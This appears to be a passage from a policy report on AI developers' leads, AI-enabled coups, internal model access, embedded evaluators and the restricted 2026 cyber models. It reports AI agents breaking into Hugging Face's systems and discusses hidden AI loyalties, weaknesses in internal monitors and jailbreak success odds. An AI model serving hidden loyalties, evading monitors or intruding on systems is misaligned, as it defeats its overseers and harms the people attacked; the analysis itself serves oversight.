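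The results also understate what A's own government could do, because it can order A to stop, while Sytsma's follower can only slow the leader from outside. But waiting for anything like a fivefold income gap would be a mistake, because a company could become dangerous long before it earned as much as the state. Sytsma warns that a follower who waits for certainty may be too late to act.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

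In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. An agreement to slow down can fail if even one large developer carries on.

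Some people want laws to slow or stop the development of advanced AI. Kokotajlo would require the larger companies to slow down and move resources from self-improving AI to medical research and serving customers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

If A and B both paused work for six months, A would keep its lead, because B would still be 2.2 months behind when they started again. An agreement that nobody may go beyond A's current level would reduce the lead, because B would catch up in 2.2 months and other developers would follow. Either kind of slowdown would fail if A kept working in secret.

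An agreement between competitors to hold back a better product is also close to the usual definition of a cartel. In the earlier example, A and B together spend $50 billion a year on chips. If they agreed to halve that, they would save $25 billion a year, and their customers would wait longer for better models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a suspicion that the calls for pacing come from a wish to slow the industry's enormous spending. A company might ask for a pause because it cares about safety or because it wants to save money, but only a company that cares about safety has much reason to accept a limit that inspectors enforce and that lets rivals catch up.

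Good intentions may not be a legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger public safety. The government can solve this problem by setting the limit itself. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which it threatened to use against Anthropic, to set up voluntary agreements with industry. Companies that follow such an agreement have some protection from competition law. But then officials would decide how fast each developer could go, which would give a head of government more power over all of them.

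An American slowdown would not bind China. Basu wants the two countries to reach a global agreement, but even without one he sees no reason to proceed at full speed. Kokotajlo adds that much of China's progress depends on American work. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones kept up their pace, China would close its average lag in about seven months. If half of China's progress depended on American advances, closing the gap would take about 14 months.

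## Who inside the company controls the capability

A's tool makes the company stronger, but it makes one person stronger only if that person can use it without anyone else's consent. If 300 engineers run the tool and can see what their colleagues ask it to do, the chief executive gains little personal advantage. If only the chief executive and two deputies can run it, the tool that puts A ahead of B also puts those three people ahead of their own staff, board and government.

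*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to obey, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. Large projects have needed many people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours.

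This check sometimes fails. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though military coups are rare in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. People who would each prefer to refuse may therefore go along because they expect everyone else to. Even then, the new rulers need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread too widely.

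AI workers could make much of that cooperation unnecessary. Suppose a chief executive's plan needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning someone outside. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or warns an outsider is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs three people, that chance rises to 86%. Adding more AI systems would not restore this check on the chief executive, because thousands of copies of one model will usually all comply or all refuse.

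### Loyal AI and exclusive access

AI systems could become openly loyal to whoever runs an institution, even without a plot. A developer that replaces its senior engineers with AI might train the AI to follow any legal instruction from management, because further ethical limits would slow the work. The AI would then accept some orders that human engineers would have refused. Forethought expects the same pressure in governments and armies, especially in a war or another emergency, when leaders are in a hurry and fewer people check what they do.

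AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their institution while serving one person. In 2025 the three authors thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, but they expected it to become easier as AI took over research and fewer people watched. Davidson told AXRP that the risk of discovery is a serious obstacle for a company's leader, because a better test might reveal the hidden loyalty years later. A president, by contrast, can demand obedient AI in public and claim that the law allows it.

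Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, military research, persuasion or strategy. They could use it even if no army or ministry relied on AI, so exclusive access could become dangerous sooner than disloyal AI in government. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because nobody else would have AI good enough to check the leader's systems. Davidson notes that a company has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in their development to get it.

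### How access narrows

Very few developers can build the best models. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. The report predicted that the number of leading projects would fall, because training costs keep rising, automated research might let one project pull away, and a government might merge the developers for security reasons. A single leading project would also have less reason to share its best models, since it would have no competitors to lose customers to.

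When a second developer gets the capability, the first loses its monopoly, but the first developer's chief executive keeps an advantage over colleagues for as long as they lack access to it.

When the report came out, many employees at AI developers could still use versions of a model with few safety limits, some months before the public got a more restricted version. The report predicts that this will change as models become more dangerous. A developer would have good reasons to keep a model that excels at hacking or weapons research away from most of its staff. Executives might exempt themselves and ask for unrestricted, unmonitored access because it saves time or reduces legal risk, and employees would find it hard to stop them. Sensible security decisions could therefore leave only a few people with full access.

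Researchers need access to the best models to do their jobs, but if AI does the research, only the people who instruct it need access. The automation of research has not gone very far yet. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research, but people still supervised that work.

Computing power also matters, because a model is of little use without chips to run it on, and senior people have a lot of influence over who gets them. Suppose A can run 100,000 copies of its tool, and its chief executive takes 2% of the chips for a private project. The project then has the equivalent of 2,000 full-time workers, none of them on the payroll. Everyone else at A still has 98% of the computing power they had before, so they might not notice.

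### Objections to the argument

Power may stay spread out without any special effort. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI may never become much better than people at persuasion or research, and that the feedback from automated research may be weak. Voters, the press and everyone else who has some power today will also try hard to keep it, but they can do so only if they know what is happening, which is difficult if progress is fast and secret. This objection is most persuasive when the threat comes from a company's leader, whose exclusive access ends when rivals catch up. It is less persuasive for a head of state, who might be able to merge the rivals.

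The argument also depends on AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought accepts. Its report is about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that run in enormous numbers. Forethought argues that work on safeguards has to start early because they must be ready before such systems exist. That seems right for easy measures such as keeping good logs, but it is a weaker argument for measures that would slow a developer down considerably.

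An AI might refuse to help. Developers already train models to turn down harmful requests, and the report recommends adding rules against helping anyone stage a coup or get around a company's security. But the leaders these rules should restrain also control the training. The law is also unclear in some of the most important cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which two authorities disagree about what is legal, and many ways to gain power, such as lobbying, are legal.

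Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, thinks leaders might hold back from seizing power because they could not be sure the AI was loyal to them rather than pursuing its own goals. He imagines the head of an AI company who lives comfortably and sees a one-in-20 chance of disaster. Davidson replies that a company that sells its model widely has already accepted much of that risk. He concedes that someone planning to seize power would probably have to spread the AI faster than a cautious company would, so fear of misalignment should deter them somewhat.

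A rough calculation suggests that fear of a disloyal AI is a weak deterrent by itself. If an executive values their present life at 1 and disaster at 0, a 5% chance of disaster deters them only if they value success at less than about 1.05. If the attempt would also fail half the time for ordinary reasons, with equally bad results, they would have to value success at more than 2.1 to go ahead. In this example, the risk that other people stop the attempt deters the executive much more than the risk that the AI is disloyal.

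Countermeasures could also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before somebody else does. Sharing the most dangerous capabilities widely would also help criminals, so Forethought instead recommends giving several trusted groups access or oversight, including auditors and legislators from different political parties. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect critical systems, roughly as Anthropic did in 2026 with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of a powerful cyber model.

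### Boards and employees

A leader determined to seize power could remove many safeguards. The three authors still expect safeguards to help, because some people would take an opportunity that arose but would not work to create one.

A company's board of directors has the clearest authority over its chief executive, whom it can dismiss. Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duties. But directors usually learn about internal models from the executives they supervise, and they may never ask who can use those models. Some boards also have little independent power. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its board could not overrule him for long.

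In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back less than a week after his dismissal. The threat worked because the company could not operate without its staff. A company that had automated its research could ignore such a threat, whether its employees sided with the board or the chief executive.

Employees can refuse an order, resign or warn outsiders, but they usually owe the company confidentiality and can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell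 who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals weakened employees' ability to act as a check on the company, even if they were justified.

### Rules on internal models

People outside a developer cannot object to the use of a model they have never heard of. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that no rule required American developers to disclose what their internal models could do. That September, California partly filled the gap with a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies with tens of billions in revenue.

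The law is also narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chief executive who quietly used a model to outmanoeuvre the board would cause no such harm, and the law does not require a company to list who has access. A state can also sue after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

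Developers decide most of what else the public learns. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the earlier February report, lists some of the private material the reviewers used: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. OpenAI kept tighter control in June, when its communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication (METR, 2026).

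### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

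The first agreements differed considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms at Anthropic. OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes many of their terms. The table compares METR's agreement with that of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers.

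| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk to staff OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
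| Publishing | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

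Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. It also said assessors can ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms quoted elsewhere support much of the article's criticism.

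Evaluators also need time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. The material was so extensive that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Financial ties can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

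Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the law gives those examiners their access, and banks cannot choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and bind themselves only by agreement, so either company could let its arrangement lapse if it became inconvenient.

These evaluators also mostly study models rather than the people who use them. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. A model that did exactly what one executive intended might pass. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR has more scope at Anthropic, where it can publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models. It could investigate how executives use the models if Anthropic gives it the relevant records.

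### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

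The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick its own auditor and method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with the government to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks around the start of February, based on the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

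The board committee is probably the accord's most useful protection against a chief executive, because auditors would report directly to independent directors. But the committee will depend on what the auditors look for, and the accord's controls concern what models do. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies must ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". The quoted commitments do not specify whose intentions count or who may use a model without restrictions.

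### What an auditor would ask

An auditor at A should first find out who has unrestricted access to the tool. Besides job titles, the auditor needs to know which accounts can use a version without safety limits, how much computing power each has used, and who can change the permissions. Suppose 300 people can use the tool under the normal rules, eight can use it without them, and two can add names to either list. Those two people control access, whatever their position in the company.

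A record of the chief executive's requests is of little use if only the chief executive's staff read it, or if an administrator can delete it. Someone who does not report to the people on the list should keep a copy and read it. Existing monitoring systems might not be good enough for this. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. OpenAI built that system to catch misbehaving AI agents, and an executive with legitimate permissions could be much harder to spot.

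The auditor also needs to know who can refuse a request. A refusal is effective only if the person learns about the request in time, can block it and will still have a job afterwards. If A requires two people to approve the removal of safety limits, but the chief executive can replace either of them the same afternoon, the rule offers little protection. Where AI agents have taken over a job, the auditor should test which requests they refuse and find out who could retrain them to accept. The auditor could also ask what happened to the last person at A who refused a request.

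## A worked case: the restricted cyber models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model seemed better at hacking than any other. The company said it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

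OpenAI reached a similar point four months later. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules. On 1 September it decided that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to allow advanced cyber work only for a small group of testers at first, and later for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

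Anthropic went first, so in this case it takes the place of developer A.

### How much better was the model?

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The institute thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

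These results are hard to convert into a capability multiplier. Going from zero completed attacks to three gives no finite ratio, while going from 16 steps to 22 gives a ratio of only 1.4. Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have had some chance of completing the attack even though it never did.

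More importantly, hacking no longer requires scarce experts. A model with a 30% success rate would complete about 300 attacks in 1,000 attempts. An expert would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to complete that many, while a developer with enough chips could make all 1,000 attempts at once.

That calculation holds only for networks as easy as the simulated one. The institute gave the model access to the network at the start, so it didn't have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. If a real defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, the model would have about a 19% chance of getting through all 32 steps without being stopped, which would reduce its success rate from 30% to 6%. If the defender had a 10% chance at each step, the success rate would be about 1%. The institute concluded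 that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Defenders reported large gains too. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, said that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, at least 17 times the usual pace. The company sells security products, and its figure covers OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The overall gain in security was smaller because repairs were slow. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. This holds back defenders much more than attackers, who don't have to fix anything.

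### What the sceptics doubted

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it, two skills that both sides tended to treat as one.

The sceptics seem to be wrong about the second skill. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend. Some of the earlier comparisons used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

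The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just offered these companies a great deal of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it.

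The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software, had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. This suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was smaller than its advantage in exploiting them, though curl is only one project and had already been searched thoroughly. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, which saves human time.

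OpenAI's claims about Astra need similar care. The model scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model. Experts also watched Astra find and exploit new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. These results are stronger evidence than the perfect score, although OpenAI was still judging its own model.

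### How long Anthropic was ahead

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. By May, GPT-5.5's result was 3 in 10, the same as Mythos Preview's in April.

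By then Anthropic had improved its own model. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, 6 successes on the first attack against the other model's 3 is weak evidence that Anthropic's model was better. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large in Anthropic's favour would occur by chance almost one time in five.

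On Epoch's index, the model was 7 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, which suggests a lead of about 4 months. The margins of error overlap, so the true lead could have been very short or much longer. Anthropic and some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, but OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before its release too.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks, so it was 4 to 7 months behind. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

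If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend and open models stay 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they will match it 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. Adding only the 4 to 7 months would give August to November 2026, but this leaves out the jump, because GLM-5.2 had matched models that came before it. The institute warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that this newer Chinese model was still significantly behind the best cyber models. The Decoder reported that it was nevertheless better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

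Attackers will gain a lot when an open model catches up. Nobody can withdraw an open model or monitor how people use it, and it may also be very cheap to run. The institute estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### Research and revenue

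Skill at hacking does little to speed up AI research. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from its general ability to write and reason about code, which does help with research. But Anthropic also says that its overall pace of progress had risen by much less than a factor of two, so any feedback from better models to faster research was too weak to turn a lead of a few months into a huge capability gap.

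A developer could instead hold back its rivals by hacking them to steal their methods or damage their systems, which would be a serious crime. Anthropic did nearly the opposite. Its first partners included Google, a direct competitor, and Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, and it helped both find weaknesses in their own systems.

The capability could also have brought in money. In Noahpinion, Smith used Mythos to illustrate his argument that people with opponents have to buy the best model. He added that defenders would have to pay even if attackers never got an equally good model, because defenders couldn't safely assume attackers lacked one. After their free use ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

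But Anthropic couldn't earn much from a model it sold to so few customers. By July its revenue was reportedly about $65 billion a year. For 200 partners to add a tenth to that, each would have had to spend more than $32 million a year. Anthropic could earn more by selling the same level of ability to everyone with the dangerous parts blocked, which it tried in June with Fable 5. By then customers could also choose GPT-5.5. The restricted model probably did more for Anthropic's reputation and its contacts with large companies than for its income, although nobody outside the company can measure that.

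### Could it have given Anthropic control over anyone?

Anthropic's position was strongest just before it told its first partners, when it knew of thousands of flaws that nobody else could repair. Some were in software that runs on a very large number of machines, so a single flaw might have opened many systems at once. If Anthropic had wanted to, it could probably have spied on or disrupted a great many organisations.

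This falls well short of control, because victims who notice an attack can repair the flaw and share the repair. A company that attacked its own country's hospitals or banks would also have faced the police, and Mythos Preview gave it no way to resist arrest. To take over a government, it would have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate or stand aside. A hacking tool might help with that by exposing secrets or disabling communications at the right moment, but no test measures how much it would help.

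The model did not give Anthropic decisive control over the American government either, because one of the government's own agencies could use it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the organisations with access included the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service.

The government's treatment of Anthropic was inconsistent, though. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By 17 April the White House was asking it for wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Twelve days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label. At about the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, saying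 that this was a security risk and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power. The company replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The export order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was a better test of who could stop the company. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying, although it objected to the order. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted some use inside the company as well as sales, though American staff could continue. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had described only one narrow way around the model's safeguards, which revealed minor flaws that GPT-5.5 could also find, but this is only one party's account of the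 dispute.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order. So the government could stop sales within hours and obtain concessions within three weeks. But it issued the order more than nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a long time compared with a lead of one to four months.

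The public knows least about who inside the company held the capability. In its April announcement, Anthropic named its main partners but did not say how many of its own staff could use the model without restrictions or who checked what they did with it. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a few people had a personal advantage.

### The power to decide who could defend themselves

Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a different kind of power. For a few weeks, only Anthropic could offer the best available tool for finding security flaws, and it chose who got access. All eleven named partners were American, and only one was a bank. Power, water and healthcare companies were poorly represented until 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

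Anthropic's rule for choosing which organisations got access was sensible. It looked for those whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic both wrote and applied the rule, and nobody it left out had a right to appeal. It also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. If the number is 200,000, about 0.1% had access in June.

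Organizations without access still benefited. A hospital, for example, gets the repair when the maker of its operating system fixes a flaw. But it gets no such help with software that a local firm wrote for it years ago, which may be its weakest point. It also can't know which flaws the partners have found but not yet fixed.

Two things limited Anthropic's power as gatekeeper. The White House had at least an informal say in the list, since Anthropic expanded it only after weeks of work with the government. Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, anyone Anthropic had turned away could also buy a model nearly as good. Anthropic alone held this power for only about a month by the institute's test, or about four months by Epoch's index.

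By autumn, two companies controlled access to the restricted cyber models. On 6 October, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, while OpenAI was deciding who could use Astra's strongest cyber features. Having two companies is an improvement because a defender rejected by one can try the other, but it won't help a defender who fails the same test at both.

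OpenAI's approach also affects people who never apply. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the previous model. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, which is why OpenAI adds further monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these extra checks may also interrupt legitimate tasks that have nothing to do with security.

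Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. When it objected to the export order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent, fair and clear legal process. It would be reasonable to expect the same of a company that decides which water suppliers can look for weaknesses in their own systems.

### The case for restricting release

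Restricted release makes sense because attacks are quicker than repairs. Suppose that, once they have the model, attackers need one week to exploit a flaw and defenders need 12 weeks to find it, fix it and install the repair. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the system is exposed for 11 weeks. If defenders get it four weeks earlier, the exposure falls to seven weeks. With an 11-week head start, there is no exposure.

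Anthropic had no good alternative in April, because it did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to block attacks while allowing defence. Restricting access was also the easiest choice to reverse, since Anthropic could widen access later but could not undo what attackers learned from a wider release.

The argument for restricted release depends on how quickly partners repair flaws. Anthropic expected many rivals to have such models in six months at the earliest. To fix 10,000 serious flaws by then, partners would have had to fix about 55 a day while the model kept finding more. The list of unfixed flaws is also extremely valuable to a thief. If repairs are slow, restricted release mostly delays the problem and gives the developer influence in the meantime, so the number of flaws fixed is better evidence of success than the number found.

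### Changing the inputs

Under the conditions of 2026, Mythos Preview briefly gave Anthropic considerable power over who could defend themselves, but it did not give Anthropic control over others. The table shows how each result would have changed if one fact had been different.

| Change | Control over others | Power over who can defend themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The lead lasts two years | Possible, if the state comes to depend on the model | Very large |
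| The model can attack but not help defenders | Still unlikely, but more damage | None |
| The model works equally well on well-defended systems | Still unlikely, but much more damage | Larger, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Anthropic tells nobody about the model | More likely, because nobody knows to act | Complete, but invisible |
| Someone releases an equal open-weight model after a month | Very unlikely | Gone after a month |

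Without the defensive use, Project Glasswing would have been pointless, because Anthropic would have had no protection to offer companies and no reason to share the model with them. Flaws would have stayed open for longer, so an attacker could have done more harm, but Anthropic would still have had no army and no defence against its own government. Officials would probably have treated the model as a weapon and taken charge of it.

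A two-year lead would matter much more. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival can, and a model with a two-year lead can handle tasks 34 times as long. No rival could then offer a comparable defence, and every bank, hospital and ministry would need Anthropic's permission to protect itself from anyone who stole or misused Anthropic's model. Cotra fears this dependence on one company's AI.

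Even then, Anthropic would not automatically have gained control over the state. The government could still have ordered it to hand over the model, and two years would have been plenty of time to act. This conclusion would change only if the armed forces and police had come to rely on a model that only Anthropic could maintain, because officials could not then switch it off without disabling their own forces.
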